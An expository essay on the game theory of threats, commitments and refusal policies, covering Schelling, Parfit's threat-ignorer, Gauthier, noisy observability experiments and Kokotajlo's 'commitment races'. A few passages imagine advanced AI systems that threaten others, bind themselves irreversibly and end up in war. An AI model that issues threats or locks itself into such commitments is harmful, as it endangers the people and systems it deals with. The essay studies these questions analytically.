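# Must a policy of refusing threats be fixed before others commit?

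## Threats, demands and what a commitment changes

Game theorists and philosophers of rational choice define a threat as a declared intention to do something worse for both sides unless the other side meets a demand. Giving in is often the less harmful choice at the time, but it shows others that threats work. An agent that never gives in removes this incentive, provided that potential threateners know its policy before they act. The economist Thomas Schelling set out many of the basic moves in the 1950s. Writers on decision theory have since returned to them, partly with software agents in mind, which might bind themselves more firmly than people can and might read one another's plans. Much of their disagreement is about timing, particularly whether a policy of refusing threats must be in place before the other side commits itself.

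One agent, the demander, asks another, the target, for 10 units of something they both value. If the target refuses, the demander can either drop the demand or carry out a threat that makes the target lose 100 units and the demander lose 40.

| What happens | Demander | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target pays | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses and the demander drops the matter | 0 | 0 |
| The target refuses and the demander carries out the threat | −40 | −100 |

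The usual way to solve such a case is to start from the last choice and work backwards. If the target has refused, the demander can no longer get the 10. Carrying out the threat would lose it 40 and dropping the matter would lose it nothing, so it drops the matter. The target can foresee this, so it expects 0 from refusing and −10 from paying, and it refuses. The size of the threatened harm makes no difference. Even a threat to inflict 1,000 would be empty, because the demander would still lose 40 by carrying it out.

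Suppose the demander now deposits 50 with a third party before making the demand, and forfeits the deposit if it fails to carry out the threat after a refusal. If the target refused, the demander would lose 40 by carrying out the threat and 50 by backing down, so it would carry out the threat. Any penalty above 40 would have the same effect. The target can foresee this too, and pays 10 to avoid losing 100. The demander collects the 10 and keeps its deposit, so it has gained by making one of its own options worse. This is a commitment, a step that removes or penalises an agent's later options so that the agent will act in a stated way when it would otherwise prefer not to.

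The threat can work even if the target is not sure that the deposit exists. If the target puts the chance at *p*, it loses 100*p* on average by refusing, so paying is better once *p* exceeds one in ten. The size of the harm matters here, because a larger harm makes paying the better choice even when the commitment is less credible.

### Binding oneself as a bargaining tactic

The idea goes back to Schelling, who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as his limit would not work, because the seller knows that he would pay more rather than lose the house. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000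 in all, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can then take $16,000 or keep the house.

Schelling noted that this doesn't always work. The other side has to see the commitment and understand it, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller might also offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. Real negotiators use rougher ways to commit themselves. Union officials stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that management can see that the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less. A government sends delegates whose position the legislature has fixed by law. In a later memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He then saw the idea at work for five years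 in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), where Schelling also distinguished a plain commitment from a threat. A plain commitment fixes what an agent will do whatever happens, as when the buyer rules out any price above $16,000, while a threat fixes how the agent will react to the other side's next move. The demander with its deposit has committed to react by harming the target if it refuses, but not if it pays.

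### The ultimatum game and Chicken

Much of the later argument uses two standard games. Both rely on the concept of a best response, which is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other side does.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose offers must be in whole dollars. A responder who always plays a best response will accept $1, since the alternative is nothing, and a proposer who knows this will offer $1 and keep $9. The proposer is in effect committed to its offer, because the rules don't allow it to make a better one after a rejection. But if the responder could visibly bind itself beforehand to reject anything below $9, the proposer's best response would be to offer $9 and keep $1. The money and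 the rules for dividing it are the same in both cases, but the larger share goes to whichever player's commitment the other must take as given.

In Chicken two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, uses payoffs in which a crash is far worse than losing face (the first number in each cell is Driver A's):

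| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

A driver's best response is to go straight if the other will swerve, getting 5 instead of 0, and to swerve if the other will go straight, getting −1 instead of −100. So there are two outcomes in which both drivers are playing best responses, one favouring each driver, and best responses alone cannot settle which one occurs. A driver can settle it by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, and gets 5. But if both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, both get −100.

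### Threats, warnings and unpaid mortgages

An agent that ignored every statement of the form "do this or I will do that" would soon be in trouble, because many such statements are not threats. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls "I will do X unless you do Y" a warning if X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if X would be worse for both. Schelling had earlier proposed the same two terms. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway, but if he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat.

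If harming the target in the running example brought the demander a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 40, the demander would go ahead after any refusal without having bound itself to anything, whatever the target's reputation for stubbornness. Paying 10 to avoid losing 100 would then be an ordinary purchase. Similarly, a bank repossesses a house after missed payments because that is how it gets its money back. A commenter on Samin's post observed that anyone who treats the mortgage as a threat to defy is going to have a bad time. Samin agreed, and added that a tenant should pay rent because the landlord would evict a non-payer to let the place to someone who does pay.

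The deposit complicates this. Once the demander stands to forfeit 50 by backing down, carrying out the threat is its best remaining option, and it can truthfully say so. Judged only by present incentives, its threat has become a warning. Schelling recognized that when the commitment comes before the announcement, the demander changes its incentives by committing and only reports them in the announcement. A target that wants to heed warnings and defy threats therefore has to ask where the demander's incentives came from. Another commenter objected to Samin that any driver will swerve for a rolling boulder, so agents have a reason to pass themselves off as boulders. Samin answered by adding origins to the rule. A driver swerves for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody set rolling to make drivers swerve, and the tenant pays only if it is sure that nobody has reshaped the landlord's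 preferences in order to extract the rent. But the driver still has to tell the two kinds of boulder apart, so a target may find it hard to apply the distinction between threats and warnings in practice.

### Refusing once and refusing as a policy

Suppose the demander has made its deposit and now demands payment. Refusing costs the target 100 and paying costs it 10, so refusing, taken alone, leaves the target 90 worse off than paying. If the two will never meet again and nobody is watching, nothing makes up for that loss.

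A refusal policy is a rule for when to turn down threats and committed demands, including in cases not yet met. It is valuable mostly because it deters threats. When the demander is deciding whether to make the deposit, it gains 10 by committing if it expects the target to pay, but loses 40 if it expects the target to refuse. If it expects refusal, it does better by not committing, which leaves it with 0. The target then keeps its 10 and suffers no harm. Parfit calls an agent with such a policy a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when he knows that this will be worse for him. Parfit adds that the threat-ignorer must be transparent, so that others cannot mistake his dispositions. Even a person who always fulfils his threats would then have no reason to threaten him.

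A refusal policy is related to a reputation for refusing but distinct from it. A child who refuses to hand over lunch money may be protecting next week's lunch money, and a single refusal is enough for that if other bullies hear of it. A refusal policy can deter even the first demander, with no history of refusals, if that demander can tell what the target would do. If the demander can't tell, the same policy, held just as firmly, leaves the target with −100.

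### The commitment race

If committing to a demand, or to refusing one, beats an opponent that plays best responses, both sides have a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) describes the result as a race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's earlier malice produced their present options. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating, and cowards, because they yield to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. When two such agents meet, each wants to have committed before the other starts working out what to do.

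Kokotajlo worries that agents will commit too hastily. An agent would normally do well to learn more before it binds itself. But if it learns what others have committed to, it will give way to them, so it has a motive to commit early, while it still knows too little to commit wisely. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each decide, after a little thought about game theory, to punish bullies severely. They have adopted slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

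Kokotajlo presented these as strong claims, vaguely stated and weakly held, and his post gives examples but no formal model. His argument also depends on a narrow kind of agent, unlike people, who care about the history of a demand and are bad at binding themselves. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. This was a real threat, since carrying it out would have been worse for everyone, but it was harmless only because she had no way to commit to it. He argues that software might be able to commit, because a program that can alter its own code can give itself a disposition that no toddler could keep up.

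Committing first in such a race helps only if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own. Schelling's essay describes two people bargaining by letter, under a custom that makes an offer binding once it is signed. One may sign while the other's letter is still in the post, and then both are bound to incompatible terms. Whoever signed earlier, perhaps by days, gains nothing from it, because the other did not know of it when he signed. By the same reasoning, a bargainer whom messages cannot reach may have the advantage, since news of the other's commitment can't deter him from making his own.

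The order that matters is what writers on decision theory call logical time. If B's choice depends on what A has chosen, or on a reliable prediction of what A will choose, then A comes first, even if B acts earlier. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* lists the ways two decisions can be related. They may be independent, which is what game theorists mean by simultaneous moves. One may depend on the other, in either direction. Or each may try to depend on the other, as when two programs choose their moves after reading each other's source code. This creates a loop with no first mover, and the programs must be written carefully to get out of it, because if each simply simulates the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

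Logical time makes it harder to say when a refusal comes too late. Suppose the demander makes its deposit on Monday and the target first hears of the demand on Tuesday. The demander moved first by the clock. But if it had predicted Tuesday's answer by studying the target, and would not have made the deposit had it predicted a refusal, then the target's answer came first in logical time. If the demander bound itself without predicting the target's answer, the target can only choose between −10 and −100. The demander also has a motive not to make that prediction. As one commenter on Samin's post put it, the two sides face what looks like the same decision, whether to let their strategy depend on the other's, and whatever makes being unmovable attractive to a target also makes it attractive to a demander. This raises the question of whether refusal protects only those who adopt it before the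 demander commits.

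## The argument that refusal must be fixed and seen first

The target in the running example can bind itself the same way the demander does. Suppose it deposits 100 with a third party, which returns the money unless the target gives in to a demand. Facing a committed demander, the target would then lose 100 by refusing and 110 by paying, so it would refuse. Its deposit has to be larger than the demander's because it must outweigh the 90 that the target would otherwise save by paying.

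### Three orders of commitment

With both deposits available, the outcome depends on who learns what, and when.

| Order of events | Demander | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target binds itself first and the demander sees it | 0 | 0 |
| The demander binds itself first and the target sees it | +10 | −10 |
| Both bind themselves before either sees the other do it | −40 | −100 |

As before, the demander makes no threat if it sees that the target is bound, and the target pays if it sees that the demander is bound. The target could still make its own deposit after seeing the demander's, but it would be choosing to lose 100. When both have bound themselves unseen, each would lose more by backing down, so the target refuses and the demander carries out the threat. Neither would have made its deposit if it had known about the other's.

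A refusal that nobody sees does not help the target. If the demander has made no deposit, the target ends up with 0 whether or not it is bound. If the demander has made one, an unbound target loses 10 and a bound target loses 100. So binding can help the target only by changing what the demander does. The demander is in a better position to commit without knowing whether the target is bound, because an unbound target will learn of the deposit when the demand arrives and will pay. The demander gains 10 if the target is unbound and loses 40 if it is bound, so committing is worthwhile whenever the demander thinks the chance that the target is bound is below one in five.

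The two commitments also have different deadlines. The target can learn of the threat at any time before it answers, but the demander has to learn of the target's commitment to refuse before making its deposit. This is the main reason to think refusal has to come first.

Schelling gave threatened people much the same advice. Their best defence is to act before anyone can threaten them over the act, and if they can't do it that soon, they may be able to commit themselves to it. Someone who threatens them after that "can only make certain the mutually disastrous consequences that he threatens". Schelling found the tactic in ordinary institutions. Police officers carried numbered tickets that they could not erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver had nothing left to concede. Yale did not let instructors change a recorded grade. Some trucks carried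 signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. The sign matters as much as the lock. If a robber learns that the driver can't open the back only after drawing a gun, the robbery has already begun, and the driver may be worse off than if he had held the key.

A forum question, *Can a pre commitment to not give in to blackmail be...*, describes a purer case. A newly elected mayor has many dark secrets that plenty of people plan to use for blackmail. The mayor livestreams a hypnotist implanting the suggestion never to give in to blackmail, in a world where nobody can break such a suggestion. Rational blackmailers then give up. The mayor committed in time because the blackmailers, though they already had plans, had not yet bound themselves to publish anything.

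A target can sometimes get the same protection without restricting its own choices. Schelling suggested sharing the risk with others before the threat is made. If an insurer covered 95 of the target's loss of 100, refusing would cost the target 5 and paying would cost it 10, so it would choose to refuse. But a demander that learned of the insurance only after making its deposit would still carry out the threat.

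### The regress

A target that understands these payoffs might reason as follows. If it waits until it hears of a demand, the demander may already have committed, and paying will then be the better choice. So it should bind itself now, before it knows whether anyone means to threaten it.

A target that checks whether any demander has already committed, and binds itself to refuse only if none has, will give in whenever it finds a committed demander. A demander that knows this has a strong reason to commit before the target checks. To remove that reason, the target has to bind itself without checking, even though checking first might seem safer.

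The demander can go through the same steps. Its threat works only on a target that is still free to pay. If it always checks for refusers and leaves them alone, targets have a reason to become refusers. If it commits without checking, a target that does check will find a committed demander and decide to stay free. So the demander, too, should commit early and without looking. When both sides follow this reasoning they arrive at −40 and −100, and nothing in the reasoning tells either of them to go second. (How often such clashes would happen, and how bad they would be, depends on a good deal else.)

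Kokotajlo accepted this symmetry in the discussion under his post. He wrote that agents have an incentive to commit first, both when the commitment is designed to exploit others and when it is designed to make them less exploitable. By "first" he meant early in the agent's own thinking, and in particular before it considers what others will do. In both cases the agent is trying to make the other side's decision depend on its own without letting its own depend on theirs.

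The demander can also attack the refusal itself. If it foresees that the target is about to make its deposit of 100, it can bind itself to inflict the loss of 100 on any target that becomes a refuser. A target that sees this commitment in time will lose 100 if it makes the deposit and 10 if it stays free and pays, so it stays free and pays. To prevent this, the target would have had to bind itself earlier to a wider policy that also defies threats against the policy itself. The demander could have forestalled that by committing earlier still to punish anyone who adopts the wider policy. The payoffs are the same each time, and only the demand changes, from handing over 10 to giving up some policy of refusal.

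A commenter on Kokotajlo's post made this point about dividing money. A responder who rejects unfair offers is trying to shape the proposer's behaviour. But the proposer can also try to shape the responder's choice of fairness standard, by finding out which one it uses and punishing it for using the wrong one. It makes sense for an agent to try to shape the other side if it expects the other side to adapt, and to adapt if it expects the other side not to. The commenter saw no general reason to expect one more than the other. Parfit's story of a man enslaved by threats on a desert island depends on the slaveholder still being open to adapting, since he has foolishly not threatened to ignore any change in the man's dispositions.

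More general rules remove the extra levels of the regress, but they leave the two sides with the same three outcomes as before and the same reason to hurry. The target can adopt a rule to refuse every threat, including any threat aimed at this rule, and the demander can adopt a rule to carry out every threat, whatever the target's policy. If the demander sees the target's rule in time, it makes no threat. If the target sees the demander's rule in time, it pays. If neither sees the other's rule in time, both suffer the harm.

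Fear of a clash slows the race to commit. Schelling observed that people who recognise the danger of both sides committing at once become more reluctant to commit at all. The target has the stronger reason to hesitate. Suppose the demander will make its deposit unless it learns in time that the target has bound itself. If the target stays free, it loses 10. If it binds itself, it loses nothing if the demander learns of this in time and 100 otherwise. Binding itself is therefore the better choice only if the chance of being seen in time is above nine in ten. The case for early refusal depends heavily on being seen in time, which the other side may partly control.

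### Blindfolds and broken radios

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless unless its maker can communicate it, and that the other side can decline to look. A driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold can't see that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, so throwing it out gains the other driver nothing. If both wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter added that a blindfolded driver could carry a laser scanner that beeps to show whether the other car has swerved. If both drivers had one, they would be back in the ordinary game and could still avoid a crash, but neither would have a reason to disable their steering.

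Kokotajlo replied that a blindfolded driver can't see the other driver, but the other driver can still see him and can tell that he will act on whatever he believed beforehand. Putting on a blindfold is therefore rather like making a commitment in the hope that the other side will notice and adjust. For this reason, Kokotajlo thought a plain blindfold would beat a blindfold with a scanner. But if each driver expects the other to bring a scanner, both may go without one and crash, so the race to commit first would continue.

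The blindfold makes its wearer impossible to influence, but whether it helps him depends on what he believed before putting it on. With Samin's payoffs, a blindfolded driver does better by going straight only if he thinks the chance that the other driver will go straight is below 5 in 104, or just under 5 per cent. If he thinks the chance is higher, he should swerve. A driver who can see him and knows how doubtful he is will then go straight and get the payoff of 5, leaving him with the losing move.

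A demander can also refuse to find out whether the target has bound itself. It then has to rely on its general opinion of targets, and makes its deposit if it thinks that fewer than one in five are refusers. Because one target's deposit doesn't change that opinion, a target facing such a demander gains nothing by committing early and could lose 100 by committing at all.

Schelling thought the target could also defeat a threat outright by interfering with communication. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't reach the victim's family, so Schelling suggested a law, which he admitted might be impractical, confining all interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Employers who rotate their watchmen, or assign them in random pairs, protect them from threats as well as from bribes. In the running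 example, a demander that can't deliver its demand can't collect the 10, and would lose 40 if it had bound itself to punish non-payment.

But this tactic, like an open refusal, has to be in place before the demander commits. By then the target must be out of reach, and the demander must know it. Schelling wrote that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a threat to which the demander is already committed. He thought that real ignorance or obstinacy might deter better than a pretence because it is more convincing, but that if the demander is unconvinced and commits anyway, both sides lose.

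A bargainer would ideally be able to send messages but not receive them. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review of the book, retells a story of two parachutists who land in unknown mountains and have to find each other. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive, so he can announce where he is but can't hear any other proposal. His partner therefore spends two days crossing the mountains to reach him, and learns afterwards that he broke the receiver on purpose. If both had broken their receivers, each would have sat on his own hill waiting for the other. Demanders and refusers who both stop listening are in the same position, but their losses are far greater.

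### When the other side sees imperfectly

The other side will often see some evidence of a commitment without being sure of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in this observation eliminates the advantage of going first.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a game that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, adapted from one of Bagwell's examples. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower then makes the same choice. (The leader's payoff is first in each cell.)

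| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader. If the follower can see the leader's move for certain, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower instead receives a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred, the two cannot settle on S. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S would treat a signal of C as an error and still play S, so the leader could switch to C and get 6.40. The only stable pair of definite choices is for both to play C, which gives the leader 3.20, as if they had moved at the same time. Bagwell showed that this holds generally for definite choices, provided the follower always has a single best response.

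Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomised choices. If the leader plays S nearly always but C now and then, the follower has a reason to act on the signals, which gives the leader a reason to keep playing S. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a stable outcome of this kind close to the one the leader would get under perfect observation. Their theory of how players choose among several stable outcomes selects this one. For games with several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that, except with specially chosen payoffs, at least one outcome of the noise-free game still holds approximately when the noise is small.

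Huck and Müller tried the game on students in Berlin, with 20 pairs at each of three levels of noise. The students played five rounds, changing partners each time. When the signal was right 99 per cent of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. When it was right 90 per cent of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, it went from 15 to 14, and Huck and Müller attributed the lapses partly to boredom. So the students kept using the first mover's strategy when the signals were unreliable, contrary to what Bagwell's result would suggest, and they used it more with practice.

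The same reasoning applies to refusal in the running example. Suppose that arranging a deposit costs the target 1, and that one time in a hundred the demander misreads whether the target is bound. A demander who is certain that the target is bound ignores any sign to the contrary and makes no threat. But then the target could skip the deposit and save 1. So no stable pair of definite choices includes a bound target, and in the only stable pair of such choices, the target stays free and pays the 10.

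If both can randomise, there is also a stable outcome in which the target binds itself about 96 per cent of the time. When the target looks unbound, the demander makes its deposit in about 11 per cent of cases and otherwise makes no threat. The target loses about 1.1 on average, much less than 10. But this outcome disappears once the demander misreads the target more than about 8 per cent of the time, because a bound target loses 100 when the demander mistakes it for an unbound one. Refusal can therefore work despite some misreading, but not much when the threatened harm is large compared with the demand. None of Huck and Müller's students faced a loss on that scale.

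With noise, the demander and the target each lose the guarantee they would have had by moving first in plain view. If the demander goes first and the target sees only imperfect evidence of the demander's deposit, a target that was sure to pay would give the demander no reason to go to the trouble of making one.

A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise can. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, when the follower has to pay a little to observe that action, both players get the same payoffs in many standard games as they would if it were invisible. A demander that already feels sure what the target has done will not pay to check, so the target has no reason to bind itself. However, commitment regains its value in models where the players are not perfectly rational, which fits the behaviour of the students in Berlin.

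### Whether there is any hurry

The argument for committing early is also an argument for committing with little thought, and this worried Kokotajlo most. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) replies that nobody needs to hurry. The post is about very capable agents (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that may never meet and that learn of one another's commitments by simulating one another. Such an agent's main deadline is the moment it reads the other's commitment. Until then it can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, because nothing the other has done can influence it. The post allows for one other, remote deadline, because an agent might use so much computing power on its decision that nobody else could simulate it and read its commitment.

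If this is right, Kokotajlo's two AI systems had no reason to fix their formulas for fairness after only a little thought. They could have worked out better ones first, so long as neither looked at the other. The author also doubted that any powerful agent could become a "rock with an ultimatum", the immovable object of the thought experiments, and have everyone else know it before making their own commitments. Others could always refuse to look until they had committed, so an agent would have to choose an ultimatum compatible with theirs.

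Not looking keeps the target from being swayed, but it doesn't deter the demander, which may commit at any time. A target that spends a year perfecting its policy without looking may commit the day after the demander does, and lose 100. The author recognised this risk, but hoped that intelligent agents would guess well enough to choose compatible claims, and that a rule for punishing small overlaps mildly would limit the losses from small errors.

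In a note dated 13 April 2025, the author became less confident. The argument assumes that both sides can think clearly about what to commit to, and finish, without accidentally imagining each other in enough detail to be open to threats. This is demanding, since a target can hardly design a good refusal policy without thinking about the demanders it is likely to meet. The author still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working.

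Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose the target has committed itself to refuse, without looking at anyone. It could have added an exception for any demander that became immovable before realising that the target would make such an exception. Against such a demander, the target would yield and give up 10 instead of losing 100. The exception does not seem to encourage more threats, because it excludes every demander whose decision it influenced, so a careful target appears to have good reason to include it. But then a demander that commits in ignorance of the exception still gets its 10. Committing irreversibly to an ultimatum may therefore still be the winning strategy, provided the agent doesn't know that it is, and the race to commit first may return.

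The comment that led the author to this problem also suggests a solution. The commenter argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even if the rock can no longer make decisions. If most of the rocks a target meets were once agents that made themselves immovable and hid the fact, the target will come to suspect every rock and refuse them all, and the disguise will stop working. This helps only if the target's refusal influences agents that committed without studying the target, including some too simple to simulate it. The author at first thought this impossible, but later allowed that a complex agent's decisions might be built out of simpler procedures, and that a simpler agent could imagine some of these and be influenced by them before it committed itself.

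## Whether it is rational to refuse once the threat has been made

Suppose the target has made no deposit and has only decided, some time ago, to refuse all threats. A committed demander now asks for 10, and the target can pay or lose 100. If paying is the only rational choice, a target that always chooses rationally will pay despite its earlier decision, and a demander that knows this will go ahead with the threat. The target then needs a lock, meaning anything that will keep it refusing when it would rather pay. But if the earlier decision gives the target a good enough reason to refuse, it needs no lock.

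### The man with the coconut

Parfit argued that refusing is irrational once the threat has been made. He imagined people who are all transparent and never self-denying, meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Among such people, someone can gain a great deal by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even at a loss to himself. The threat-fulfiller is otherwise self-interested, so he makes no threat that he expects to leave him worse off.

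In the case called "My Slavery", two such people share a desert island, and one of them becomes a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other man work for him by threatening to explode it. Killing him would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. He only has to leave his slave's life worth living, or the slave would have no reason to give in. The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, which gives the slaveholder every reason to stop. The slaveholder might still make a threat by mistake, but the risk is worth taking because the slave is so wretched.

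In the sequel, "How I End My Slavery", the slaveholder does make that mistake. He briefly forgets that the freed man has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless the freed man hands over a coconut he has just picked. The freed man now believes that it is rational to ignore threats, so he keeps the coconut, knowing what will happen, and both men die.

Parfit thought it was rational for the man to acquire this disposition and the belief that went with it. He was willing to concede that someone who acts on such a belief is not himself irrational, or is at most "rationally irrational". But he thought the act itself was irrational, because it is disastrous for the man and better for no one. The case is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, the act is rational. A belief can be worth having and still be false.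 Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, illustrated this with a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie.

On this view, the freed man needed something to hold him to refusing threats, and his new belief did that. Parfit assumed that the man could not have become a threat-ignorer while still thinking it irrational to ignore threats. If he had kept his old beliefs, he would have handed over the coconut, and the slaveholder, seeing this, would have kept threatening him.

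Appendix A of *Reasons and Persons* compares the benefits of two dispositions, ignoring threats and carrying them out. A person who only ignores threats can avoid a loss but can't end up better off than he was when nobody made any, whereas a threat-fulfiller can gain at other people's expense. Parfit argued that each person would benefit from adopting both dispositions, so long as this did not cause everyone else to do the same. If everyone did, they would all risk an accident like the one with the coconut, and might all be worse off than before. Nobody would then gain from being disposed to carry out threats, and a person might do well to give up that disposition. But he would still have good reason to go on ignoring threats, because a few of the others might make them.

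All this depends on transparency. Parfit noted that in the real world, people could not prove they were threat-ignorers by ignoring a threat when doing so was slightly worse for them, because someone who only wanted to look like a threat-ignorer would do the same.

### Planning around a later choice, or sticking to the plan

The man with the coconut gained from his disposition before he had to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a purer case of this kind, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Whether you get the money will be settled hours before it is time to drink, so by then you will have no reason to drink. If you realise this at midnight, you may be unable to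 form the intention, and then you get nothing. The rules forbid you to lock yourself in by hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and picks the best plan it will actually carry out. In the running example, a sophisticated target knows it would pay a committed demander, so it does not count on refusing. It can accept that it will pay, or it can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his companions tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

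A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else. Odysseus would not have needed the rope if he had been resolute enough. Edward McClennen, the philosopher most closely associated with resolute choice, defended it as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, a rational agent deliberates in whatever way serves its concerns best, which does not always mean picking the best act at each moment. In the toxin puzzle, for example, someone willing to drink the toxin gets the million. A resolute agent also saves the time and money it would take to bind itself in advance.

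It is hard to explain why the later self should keep a resolution it no longer likes. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answered that the later self has an incentive to keep it when resolute choice gives the best outcome. This is at least arguable for the toxin drinker, who received a million dollars because of the resolution, though many philosophers still find it absurd to drink. It is harder to believe for a target facing a demander that has already committed itself, because the resolution has failed to prevent the threat and the target would lose another 90 by keeping it.

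### What the commitment has earned

This difference between commitments that have succeeded and those that have failed is central to Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He began with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together, but the farmer whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida. Once he has had his neighbour's help, he will gain nothing by returning it. The neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on a person's life, including the opportunities it opens. A farmer who can be relied on to return help will receive it, so it is rational for him to return it even when he would then do better not to.

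Gauthier had once applied similar reasoning to threats without any such limit, and Parfit described how he later revised this view. At first, Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you had good reason to think that acquiring it would make your life go better. He accepted the implication that the man should keep the coconut and die. Later he added that you must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make your life go better. The man could then rationally give up the coconut, since he has just learned that acting on his disposition would get him killed.

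Parfit replied with a changed story, in which the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so the revised rule still implies that he should die rather than hand over the coconut, even though he could soon be free if he handed it over. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes your life go better. But then it would also be rational to break any promise you could break quickly and in secret, and his theory was meant to show that it is rational to keep such promises.

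Gauthier's 1994 test for keeping a commitment compares how you expect your life to go if you keep it with how it would have gone if you had never made it. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if he is better off than with no deal. Promises usually pass this test, because the person keeping one has already received what he wanted. Single threats normally fail it, because a threat you have to carry out hasn't worked, and you would have been better off not making it.

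Like a threat, a vow to refuse succeeds only if the target never has to act on it. Parfit's appendix treats ignoring threats as a special case of fulfilling one's own threats. In the running example, a target that keeps a single vow against a committed demander ends with −100, whereas without the vow it would have paid and ended with −10. Under Gauthier's test, it should therefore pay, so it needs a lock if it wants to be sure of refusing.

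A general policy of refusing can leave the target better off even when a single refusal does not. Gauthier gave the example of a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but the firm may still be better off than it would be without the policy. Suppose that a target without a refusal policy would face a series of demands for 10 and pay them all. If the policy fails to deter one demand, refusing costs the target 90 more than paying, so the policy must also save it at least nine other payments. If it does, the target can rationally refuse even if nothing locks it into the policy.

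If the threatened harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the policy would have to save 99 other payments to be worthwhile. Gauthier held that no rational policy could include what he called apocalyptic threats, which would harm the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could benefit it. The same limit would apply to refusals. A target therefore most needs to lock in its refusal when the threatened harm is very large, and a demander that knows this has a reason to threaten something worse.

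The demander can use the same test. It gains 10 when a threat succeeds and loses 40 when one fails, so a policy of making and fulfilling threats breaks even at four successes per failure. If it expects at least that many, it doesn't need a deposit either. Gauthier suggested that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resistance, and that threats might never be rational among fully rational people, but he did not develop the argument. MacIntosh (2022) found problems with both Gauthier's earlier and later theories and proposed another. He judged it by Gauthier's standard of how well obeying a theory would serve an agent's aims.

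### Intending to do what one thinks irrational

We might be able to get the benefits of a refusal policy without deciding whether refusing is itself rational. In Parfit's account of the debate over nuclear deterrence, David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that one can't accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit thought this misdescribed the policy, because the disposition to retaliate deters the attacker and the act is only an unwelcome side effect of that disposition.

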